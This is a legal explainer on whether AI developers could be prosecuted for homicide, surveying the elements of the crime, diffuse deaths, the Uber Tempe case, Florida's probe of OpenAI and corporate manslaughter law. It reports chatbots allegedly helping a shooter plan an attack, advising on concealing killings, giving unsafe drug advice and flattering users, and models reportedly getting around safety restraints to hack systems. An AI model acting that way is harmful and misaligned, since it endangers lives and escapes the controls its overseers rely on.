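# Criminal Homicide Law and AI Developers: Could Diffuse Deaths Be Prosecuted?

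## What must a prosecutor prove in a homicide case, and why are diffuse deaths hard?

Criminal homicide means causing another person's death with a blameworthy state of mind. It ranges from murder to negligent homicide and includes many unintended killings, such as those by drunk drivers. American prosecutors charge companies as well as individuals with homicide, and lawyers have begun to ask whether companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence could be charged too. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies in December 2026, after investigators and families had linked AI chats to a mass shooting in Canada and to suicides in Florida and Texas. The prosecutors asked only for safeguards and meetings, but most of them also decide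 whom to charge with homicide.

Diffuse deaths occur when an AI system makes death slightly more likely for a great many people, so that statisticians can estimate the number of deaths but nobody can identify the victims. They are harder to prosecute than a death linked to a chat transcript because they fit badly with what a prosecutor must prove in a homicide case.

### The elements

American homicide law is mostly state law and varies by state. The usual reference point is the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962 as a template for legislatures. Under Article 210, reprinted in Open Casebook's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, anyone who "purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently causes the death of another human being" commits criminal homicide. A prosecutor therefore has to prove conduct, a death, a causal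 link between them, and one of these mental states.

Prosecutors rarely have difficulty proving the conduct element of homicide. In *Climate Homicide* (2024), a law-review article in favour of prosecuting oil companies over climate deaths, Arkush and Braman explain that homicide is a "result" crime. Unlike perjury, where the lie itself is the offence, homicide can involve almost any conduct, if it caused a death and the defendant had a culpable state of mind. Training, releasing or running a model would each meet the conduct requirement.

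Unlike an act, a failure to act counts only where the defendant had a legal duty to act. The standard illustration is the D.C. Circuit's *Jones v. United States* (1962). A ten-month-old boy died of malnutrition, weighing under eight pounds, after living in the home of a family friend, and a jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter. The appeals court thought the evidence of neglect was strong enough to support a verdict, but it reversed because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they must first find a legal duty to feed the child. The court listed four sources of such a duty: a statute, a status such as parenthood, a contract, and voluntarily taking over the care of a helpless person and cutting that person off from other help.

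None of the four fits a chatbot company and its users well, though a new safety statute could change that. A prosecutor would probably not need to rely on an omission anyway, because releasing a chatbot without a suicide safeguard is an act, and the missing safeguard is evidence of how careless the release was.

Causation has two parts. First, the conduct must be a but-for cause, meaning that without it the death would not have happened when it did. Hastening a death therefore counts as causing it, as Arkush and Braman stress. Second, the conduct must be a proximate cause, meaning that the death was foreseeable enough and closely enough connected to the conduct for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Under section 2.03 of the Code, which appears in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, an unintended death must generally fall within the risk that the defendant knew about or should have known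 about. A death of the same general kind still counts unless it is "too remote or accidental". It is no defense that the person who died was not the one the defendant thought he was putting at risk.

The remaining element is the mental state. Purpose means that killing is the aim, and knowledge means awareness that death is "practically certain". Nobody supposes that a chatbot company wants its customers dead, so the argument over AI developers is mostly about the two lower states, recklessness and negligence. According to the University of Missouri–Kansas City's *Model Penal Code* page, someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" is reckless if doing so is a "gross deviation from the standard of conduct" expected of a law-abiding person in the same position. Someone who "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" is negligent if failing to see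 it is a "gross deviation from the standard of care that a reasonable person would observe". The main difference is whether the defendant was aware of the risk. How a company, as opposed to an employee, can be aware of anything is a separate problem.

The word "unjustifiable" gives developers their most natural defence. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, the official notes to Hawaii's version of the Code, explains that a person can run even a substantial risk for a proper purpose without being reckless. The usual example is a surgeon, but the maker of any useful product with a small lethal side effect can make the same argument. The word "gross" also matters, because it separates criminal negligence from the ordinary carelessness that is enough to win damages. Open Casebook explains that punishing people for failing to notice something they should have noticed can be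 unjust, so many jurisdictions set the bar higher.

### The grades of homicide

The same conduct can support any grade of homicide. What separates the grades is mainly the defendant's mental state.

Negligent homicide, the least serious form of criminal homicide, is causing death through criminal negligence. The Model Penal Code makes it a third-degree felony. It is unusual because very few other serious offences apply to a person who never noticed the danger. Involuntary manslaughter, the relevant form of manslaughter here, is causing death recklessly. It is a second-degree felony under the Code, and some states accept gross negligence instead of recklessness.

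Under the misdemeanor manslaughter rule, a prosecutor can convict someone of manslaughter if they committed a minor crime and a death resulted, without proving that they were reckless about killing. Arkush and Braman write that some states accept any misdemeanor, while others accept only those that are wrong in themselves or inherently dangerous. They suggest fraud as the underlying crime for oil companies. An AI developer that lied to the public about its safety testing would face the same argument, and would answer that the lie did not cause the death.

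Depraved-heart murder is an unintentional killing by someone whose recklessness showed extreme indifference to human life. Under the Code it is a first-degree felony, the same as a deliberate killing. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI, uses a California case, *People v. Knoller*, to show how bad the facts usually are. Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs that she admitted she could not control. After repeated warnings to her and about 30 incidents of lunging, biting or threatening, the dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. The California Supreme Court held that this kind of murder requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life.

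Felony murder is a killing in the course of a felony, which counts as murder even if the defendant never thought about the risk of death. The drafters of the Code disliked the rule and kept only a presumption of extreme indifference for robbery, rape, arson, burglary, kidnapping and felonious escape. None of these resembles what a software company does. Some states have broader rules, but felony murder is still the least promising of these theories for prosecuting AI developers. The most serious category is purposeful and knowing killings, which hardly anyone proposes to charge in this setting.

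### Proof, and how a damages suit differs

The prosecutor must prove each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court made this a constitutional rule in *In re Winship* (1970), a case about a twelve-year-old accused of stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The New York judge found against the boy on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the accusation was more likely true than not, and acknowledged that the proof might not meet the criminal standard. The Supreme Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt of "every fact necessary to constitute the crime" because a convicted person can lose his liberty and will certainly be stigmatized.

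A family that sues over a death has less to prove than a prosecutor. The preponderance standard applies, and ordinary negligence is often enough. The family wants compensation, and the defendant stands to lose money. In a criminal case, the state brings the charge to condemn and punish. An individual may go to prison, and a company may be fined and have a conviction on its record. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the parties to a civil suit share the risk of a mistake about equally, while in a criminal trial society bears nearly all of it.

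Civil and criminal cases can be confused because both may use the word "manslaughter". Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents families against AI companies, announced three suits against OpenAI in October 2026 that plead manslaughter alongside negligence and product liability. Its page on an earlier case describes the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, as the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, committed manslaughter. These are civil cases. If the families win, they will collect damages, but no one will be convicted of a crime. They may also settle, as the parties to one suit over a teenager's suicide were trying to do when Michigan Public (2026) reported on it in April.

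### What makes deaths diffuse

Most of these lawsuits concern deaths that are not diffuse, with a named person, a date and a transcript that a jury can read. Deaths are diffuse when many people were already dying of the same cause, the product raises each person's risk only a little, and nothing about an individual death shows whether the product caused it. Lawyers who bring damages suits over pollution and toxic chemicals face the same difficulty. Arkush and Braman collect complaints from that field, where the ideal case has one plaintiff with a clear injury and one identifiable defendant, but industrial harm seldom involves either.

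AI could produce such deaths by three routes. The most familiar is conversation that contributes to a user's suicide or violence. ABC News describes a 14-year-old in Florida who shot himself in 2024 after discussing suicide with a Character.AI chatbot. A suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, covered by Fortune (2025), alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to challenge users' false premises. In another suit, described in Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. These are allegations about individuals whose conversations someone later read. In the diffuse version, an overly agreeable chatbot would leave a much larger number of users a little worse off, in conversations that would not shock a jury.

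Misuse by third parties differs because the user already intends harm and the system makes it easier. The prosecutors who wrote in December 2026 worry about tactical advice and help with printing guns or buying them illegally. The victims of a shooting are easy to identify, but the system's contribution is uncertain. It may be unclear whether the attacker would have succeeded without the help, or whether attackers across the country became slightly more capable and killed a few more people.

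AI errors and autonomous actions can cause deaths without anyone intending harm. Just Security points out that generative systems may answer the same question differently each time and may behave in ways their makers did not expect, and that these problems are worse in systems that plan and act on their own. Even a single mistake is hard to prove if investigators cannot reproduce it. With enough uses, a very low error rate also produces a steady number of deaths. If an assistant answered a billion medical questions a year and got one in ten million fatally wrong, a hundred people would die each year, and few of their families would think to look at the assistant.

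In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chatbot with 100 million users. At roughly the American suicide rate, 14,000 of them would kill themselves in a given year. Instead, 14,280 do, or 2 percent more than expected.

Much of a homicide case against this company would be straightforward, because it released and ran the chatbot and the deaths are on record. The victims' anonymity does not prevent proof of the mental state either, because recklessness is about a risk and a person can knowingly endanger strangers. Arkush and Braman quote legal authority that the extreme indifference needed for depraved-heart murder is to "human life generally", not to the particular victim's life.

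Diffuse deaths are hard to prosecute because homicide requires proof that the defendant caused the death of a human being, and 14,280 death certificates would not show which deaths the chatbot caused. Arkush and Braman argue that a prosecutor may proceed even when it is uncertain which death a defendant caused, but the cases they cite support this less than they appear to. In one, several people fired guns and a bystander died, and in another, a drag race ended in a death. The courts in those cases knew who had died but were unsure how to divide causal responsibility. In the hypothetical chatbot case, the defendant is known but the victims are not.

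Investigating one user's death closely might not help either. In *Addington* the Supreme Court observed that the reasonable-doubt standard works in criminal trials because the questions there concern "specific, knowable facts", and it doubted whether a state could ever prove by that standard that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. Whether a particular user, perhaps already depressed, would have lived through the year without the chatbot seems much closer to that psychiatric question than to the question of who took $112 from a pocketbook.

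## Has any AI company been prosecuted over a death?

By early December 2026 no prosecutor had publicly charged an AI developer with homicide. Two cases came closest. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable for the death of a pedestrian killed by one of its self-driving test cars. In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. The state has since announced a civil suit but no charges.

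### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television show, and video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down before the crash.

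The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted her path correctly, because it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had delayed hard braking by one second to reduce false alarms. The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

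The news site The Information later reported that a manager in Uber's testing operation had emailed executives five days before the crash, warning that the cars were routinely in accidents.

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa's prosecutors had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but her letter did not explain why. She sent the file back to Maricopa County and recommended that the police get an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen that night, which matters mainly to a case against the driver.

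The most likely explanation is that Vasquez's inattention came between Uber's decisions and the death. Uber had hired her to catch this kind of failure, so a defence lawyer could argue that the system was unsafe only because she was not watching. Polk also made her decision eight months before the Board published its full findings about Uber's safety culture. But this is guesswork. No court ruled on the question, so Polk's decision does not bind other prosecutors.

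Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime that does not require a death, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Vasquez, who had the least say in how the car worked, is the only person convicted of any crime over Herzberg's death, and nobody has been convicted of homicide.

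California prosecutors also charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, after a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. Tesla faced no charges.

Federal prosecutors charged the self-driving car company Cruise with filing a false report about a 2023 crash in which one of its driverless cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The pedestrian survived. In 2024 Cruise admitted the crime, paid a $500,000 fine and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company complies with its terms. A false report is far easier to prove than a homicide because the prosecutor only has to compare what the company wrote with what it knew.

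### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with two counts of first-degree murder and several counts of attempted murder. They intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026).

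*Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), an AFP article published in The Star, describes evidence that Ikner asked ChatGPT which weapon and ammunition would suit his attack, and when and where he could cause the most casualties. Investigators say the chatbot answered.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which relies partly on a suit by a victim's widow, later gave more detail. Ikner asked how many deaths it would take for a school shooting to get national attention, and ChatGPT replied that context mattered as well as numbers. He also asked when the student union was busiest and, less than a day before the attack, what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate his handgun.

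Some of these answers would be harmless in another conversation, since new gun owners and criminology students ask similar things. The sequence as a whole looks damning, and a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI was culpable in letting a sequence like that go unnoticed or uninterrupted.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an initial inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). On 21 April, after prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs, he made the inquiry a criminal one. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

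ChatGPT is not a person, so Florida cannot charge it, and no jury can find that it had a guilty mind. The state would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had one. Uthmeier's office pointed to Florida's accomplice law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. He had not decided whom to charge, if anyone. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that he was still considering whether the corporation could be criminally liable, and AFP reports that he left open charges against employees.

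The Office of Statewide Prosecution subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on cooperating with the police and reporting crimes. The subpoena covered March 2024 to 17 April 2026, a year after the shooting, and prosecutors asked for the date of every change in that period. They also asked for organisational charts of OpenAI's leadership on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on those dates. With these records they could work out who was responsible for which rule and when.

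The published list of subpoenaed records does not include safety test results, internal warnings or staff messages, which are the records most likely to show that someone at OpenAI knew of the danger and carried on anyway. Prosecutors can issue more subpoenas, but this one is more useful for identifying a defendant than for proving a mental state.

OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told Schneider that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. She added that the company had volunteered information to the police.

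Waters was making two legal points. If the information was easy to find elsewhere, the attack would probably have happened without ChatGPT, so ChatGPT was not a but-for cause of the deaths. And if ChatGPT encouraged nothing, it is harder to call anyone at OpenAI an accomplice. The first point is strong, since Ikner allegedly already had a gun, his stepmother's former service weapon. It is weaker for the explanation he received minutes before the shooting. If he had needed longer to find it, he might have encountered different people, and these two victims might have lived. A jury is unlikely to be sure whether they would have.

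### Which charges are plausible?

The law professors AFP consulted in May 2026 considered a prosecution realistic but difficult. They thought the two most plausible charges would rest on negligence or recklessness, rather than on the accomplice theory that Uthmeier's office had described. Prosecutors could then argue that OpenAI was careless about a known danger, without having to show that anyone there wanted to help a killer.

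Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah said the case was so tricky because a product had encouraged the crime. When American prosecutors have convicted large companies, they have usually been able to point to executives, salespeople or engineers who cut corners. Here they would have to trace a few bad answers back to somebody's decision. Tokson thought a clear-cut case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough. He said a conviction without them was possible in theory but difficult in practice. The Tempe case suggests that he may be optimistic, because Uber's executives had received a written warning and it did not lead to a charge.

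AFP adds that charges of this kind are often misdemeanours. In Florida, it is a misdemeanour to expose someone to injury, or to injure them, through culpable negligence, which is close to recklessness. Causing a death that way is manslaughter, a felony. A prosecutor who doubted that ChatGPT caused the deaths could therefore bring the lesser charge, but it would not be a homicide charge.

Brandon Garrett of Duke University stressed the burden of proof and said regulation by Congress and the federal government would be "a much more sensible system". Tokson thought civil suits were more viable, although he expected even a conviction with a modest sentence to seriously damage a company's reputation. No civil case against an AI company over a death had produced a judgment when AFP wrote.

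### Florida's civil suit

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The state accuses OpenAI of deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. It wants damages and an order to stop. The Florida Attorney General's Office said in its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, that the criminal investigation was continuing.

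Some of the complaint's language resembles that of an indictment. The state accuses Altman of "utter disregard for the risk to human life", which is close to how courts describe depraved-heart murder, and says that ChatGPT has "aided and abetted" more than one multiple murder in Florida. Its second example is the killing of two University of South Florida students, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon, in 2026. But the advice the complaint describes in that case was about disposing of bodies, changing a car's identification number and whether the police check cars at a crime scene. Advice on covering up a killing does not cause the death unless the killer would have held back without it.

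The complaint also describes a death that would suit a manslaughter charge better than the shooting does. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine a herbal supplement with an anti-anxiety drug. Nobody meant to kill him, there is no gunman for OpenAI to blame, and the danger came directly from the chatbot's alleged mistake. But a Florida prosecutor could not easily charge a death in Texas, and Florida has chosen to pursue the shooting case.

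OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, arguing that the state's claims referred to a federal law on children's privacy. In July Florida asked the judge, Aileen Cannon, to send it back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The case returned to state court in September, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

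Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without guardrails set by third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. According to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026), the motion goes beyond the shooting and relies on incidents in which OpenAI's models got around safety restraints, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face and unauthorised access to an Australian health department's site. It also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour, most of which had caused no known real-world harm.

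OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI had recently paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

An injunction of this kind would do more to OpenAI than a manslaughter conviction, which would bring a fine and a criminal record. An injunction also requires much less proof, because the state can ask a judge to prevent future harm without showing beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI caused a past death. Earlier in September, Uthmeier had proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026), which suggests he doubts existing criminal law will reach OpenAI. He was also running for election in November, and opening an investigation takes far less evidence than winning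 a conviction.

### Tumbler Ridge and the prosecutors' letters

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar attacked a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nine people died, including the attacker. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. Staff had discussed telling the Canadian police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. It contacted the police after the shooting.

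This is the clearest evidence so far that people at an AI company looked at a future killer's conversations before the killing. That makes OpenAI's awareness of the danger easier to prove than in Florida, where nothing made public shows that any employee saw Ikner's chats in time. The conduct would be harder to prosecute, because OpenAI would be accused of staying silent, and Canada, like the United States, punishes an omission only where there was a legal duty to act. Neither country generally requires companies to report dangerous customers. Prosecutors could instead build a case on the conversations themselves, but Florida's complaint mentions Tumbler Ridge in a single line and quotes nothing that ChatGPT wrote to the attacker. Canadian prosecutors have announced no charge against OpenAI.

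American prosecutors outside Florida have so far chosen to write letters. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others for stronger protections after chatbot conversations that they linked to self-harm and violence (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The 21 members of Prosecutors Against Gun Violence who wrote on 3 December 2026 included the district attorney of every New York City borough and the chief prosecutors of Denver and Seattle.

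According to ABC News, the group wants chatbots to refuse to explain how to modify firearms illegally, build untraceable guns or avoid a background check. When a user shows interest in guns along with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a crisis mode that the user cannot escape by calling the conversation a role play. The group also wants humans to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. Companies should also publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them. The group complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who plan to harm others, and that OpenAI's rules on weapons are vague.

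The letters contain no threat of prosecution, but they could matter in a later criminal case. A company that has received a letter describing a danger will find it harder to convince a jury that it was unaware of the danger. Adopting the safeguards would give the company a good defense against a charge of recklessness, while a prosecutor could use a refusal as evidence.

### The distance from diffuse deaths

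All of these investigations began with a known death and recorded evidence. In Tempe, investigators had sensor data accurate to a tenth of a second, and in Florida they have chat logs and two named victims. Prosecutors still declined to charge Uber, and after more than seven months Florida had not announced a charge against OpenAI. A prosecutor pursuing diffuse deaths would have no named victim or transcript, and would face the same problems establishing who at the company knew what.

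Florida's complaint includes some evidence about users in general. The state cites a survey in which 13 percent of teenagers who used AI chatbots reported exposure to suicidal messages, and 15 percent said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. The survey indicates that harmful conversations are common, but it does not show how many of those teenagers died or how many would have died anyway.

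The state also cites a study in which people who used AI to interpret medical symptoms got the diagnosis wrong about as often as people who relied on their own judgment. That may be a fair point against advertising ChatGPT as a health adviser, but in a homicide case it would help the defence. If people make about as many errors without the chatbot, the study is no evidence that the chatbot caused additional deaths.

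Florida can use such figures in its consumer-protection and nuisance claims because it does not have to prove that OpenAI killed any particular person. In the criminal investigation, the state has relied on one gunman's chat logs.

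## When is a company itself guilty of a killing?

When Florida opened its criminal investigation, the attorney general was considering whether OpenAI itself, as well as its employees, could be guilty. A company cannot itself notice or ignore a danger, so courts and legislatures have had to decide whose conduct and whose state of mind count as the company's. Their answers differ enough that, on the same facts, a developer could be guilty in one country but not in another.

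### Whose fault counts as the company's

Under American federal law, a court can attribute any employee's fault to the company. Lawyers once doubted that a corporation could commit a crime. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose managers had arranged illegal rebates for a sugar shipper. As Mukherjee and Chang note in *Operational Agency* (2026), the Court extended respondeat superior, until then a rule about who pays damages, to criminal cases.

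A company is guilty of a killing if the prosecutor proves that an employee committed the crime, with whatever mental state it requires, while acting within the scope of the job and intending, at least partly, to benefit the company. The employee's rank and the quality of the company's safeguards make no difference. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) criticizes the rule for ignoring safeguards. If an engineer recklessly switched off a chatbot's suicide safeguard to keep users talking, and a user died as a result, that would be enough to convict the company.

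The rule works less well when no one person knew all the relevant facts. One team at an AI company may know that a model failed a safety test while another team, unaware of the result, decides to release it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. That case concerned unreported cash withdrawals, and other courts have been wary of following it. Recklessness is also harder to establish this way than knowledge, because nobody in this example consciously disregarded the risk.

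Homicide is mostly a matter for the states, many of which use a narrower rule from the Model Penal Code. For a serious crime such as manslaughter, the prosecutor must show that the board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" it. The engineer's act alone would not be enough. Critics accuse Uber of recklessly tolerating a danger in Tempe. *When AI Kills*, an analysis published by the Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC, cites the researcher Helen Stamp's view that Uber's senior managers tolerated a reckless testing programme, although prosecutors declined to charge the company.

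England began with a much narrower rule. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Corporate Manslaughter*, a company could be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence only if someone senior enough to embody it, its "controlling mind", was personally guilty. The rule's best-known failure was the case against P&O, which operated the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The ferry left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The court accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but the case collapsed because prosecutors could not prove that any director was personally guilty. Large companies benefited most from the rule because their directors were furthest from the work that caused deaths.

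### The 2007 Act and its successors

Parliament replaced the rule for deaths with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A prosecutor must prove that the company owed the dead person a duty of care, that the way it managed or organised its activities was a gross breach of that duty, and that the breach caused the death. A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation". Senior management's part in the breach must also have been substantial, although it need not be a gross breach alone. Prosecutors can combine the failings of several people.

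Several features of the Act would help prosecutors bring a case against an AI developer. It covers duties owed when supplying goods or services, so a judge could find that a chatbot company owed one to its users. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that prosecutors need not prove that the company foresaw the risk, since a corporation cannot foresee anything. A jury can instead consider near misses, cost-cutting and a company's neglect of its own written procedures. The breach need only have made a "more than minimal" contribution to the death. The Act also covers companies incorporated abroad if the fatal harm happened in the United Kingdom, so an American developer could face trial over the death of a user in Leeds.

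Convictions and fines for corporate manslaughter have been modest. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 prosecutions from 2011 to 2023, of which 29 ended in guilty verdicts or pleas and 11 in acquittals. According to the British Safety Council's *Is the corporate manslaughter regime now redundant*, almost all convictions up to 2020 were of smaller companies, where prosecutors could find a senior manager close to the failure. Recent cases fit that pattern, with defendants in *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a review by the law firm Kingsley Napley, including a nursery, a rainwater company and two waste firms. The largest manslaughter fine it lists is £2 million, for Greenfeeds, where two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed after the company had ignored repeated warnings. Sentencing guidelines allow fines of up to £20 million, and a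 judge can also order a company to fix the problem and publicise its conviction.

One of two pending cases that could test the Act against bigger organisations concerns the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. Police have sent prosecutors their full files and asked them to consider charges including corporate manslaughter, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Prosecutors have promised decisions before June 2027.

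The other case involves the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. More than 900 people faced prosecution in the resulting scandal, and a public inquiry heard that 13 people took their own lives. The Justice Gap's *Police consider corporate manslaughter charges in Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026) reports that police have asked prosecutors for advice on corporate and gross negligence manslaughter, although their main focus is perjury and perverting the course of justice. Horizon is the closest existing parallel to a chatbot that makes its users' lives worse, because the harm began with a faulty program and reached people unevenly. But court records showed what had happened to Horizon's victims, and people at the Post Office decided to accuse them. Police plan to submit their files in late 2027 or early 2028 if they get the staff they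 need, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Operation Olympos investigation update* (2026).

Parliament has since widened the general rule too. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, a company commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of his authority. The law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a senior manager can be well below board level, for example the head of a division. Unlike American law, the Act does not require the manager to have meant to benefit the company, and good compliance procedures are no defence.

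At least two law firms, Keystone Law and Kingsley Napley, think the new rule in section 250 covers manslaughter. Keystone Law's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) treats gross negligence manslaughter as the clearest illustration of the rule, since a prosecutor who proves one safety manager guilty might no longer need to show that senior management as a whole failed. But section 20 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (2007) abolished that offence "in its application to corporations". A company would argue that section 250 cannot make it guilty of a crime that Parliament has abolished for companies, and a prosecutor would answer that the later and broader Act prevails. The argument matters less for a developer that makes all its decisions in California, because the new rule generally excludes conduct wholly abroad unless the company could have committed the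 offence there itself.

Canada has gone furthest in combining the conduct of several people. For crimes of negligence, section 22.1 of its Criminal Code lets a prosecutor put together what two or more employees, agents or contractors did and ask whether one person who had done all of it would be guilty. The prosecutor must also show that the senior officer responsible for that part of the business, or the senior officers together, departed markedly from the care that could have prevented the offence. In the example of the failed safety test, the testers' silence and the release team's haste could together make up the crime if the executives in charge had been seriously careless about how the two teams communicated.

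But the convictions CIPPIC describes are for ordinary industrial accidents. Metron Construction pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death after an overloaded scaffold collapsed in Toronto, killing four workers, and an appeal court raised its fine from $200,000 to $750,000. Detour Gold, a mining company, pleaded guilty after cyanide killed an employee.

### What prosecutors have achieved against large companies

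In 1978 a van struck a Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway, the fuel tank caught fire, and three teenagers died. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide. According to Just Security's summary, prosecutors argued that executives knew about the flaw in the tank and consciously left it alone to save money. Because Indiana's reckless homicide law was newer than the car, prosecutors had to focus on Ford's failure to warn owners or repair the cars in time, rather than on the design itself. Ford faced a maximum fine of $30,000, but the jury acquitted it in 1980.

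Just Security treats the Pinto case as proof that prosecutors can bring such charges and as a sign that convictions are hard to win. The case also shows how prosecutors deal with a product that kills repeatedly. Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear-end collisions, and the magazine *Mother Jones* had estimated at least 500. The Indiana prosecutor charged only three deaths, all from one crash in his own county.

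Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, is the clearest example of a large company admitting to mass homicide. In November 2018 a worn hook on one of its transmission towers failed and started the Camp Fire, which nearly destroyed the town of Paradise. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 felony counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire* reports that at the hearing the judge read out each victim's name while the chief executive looked at photographs of the dead on a screen.

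The grand jury had the kind of evidence a prosecutor would want against an AI company. In 2007 a PG&E engineer asked for $800,000 to replace part of the line, warning that failure was "imminent". The company allocated $200,000, then cancelled the work in 2009. A tower on the same line collapsed in 2012 and pulled down four more, and PG&E did not act on an engineer's recommendation to inspect the other towers. When the fire happened, PG&E was also on probation for a federal conviction over a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people.

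Even so, the criminal penalty was the maximum fine of $3.5 million, plus $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. The fine was less than $42,000 for each death. The company's bankruptcy settlements, by contrast, set aside $13.5 billion for wildfire victims.

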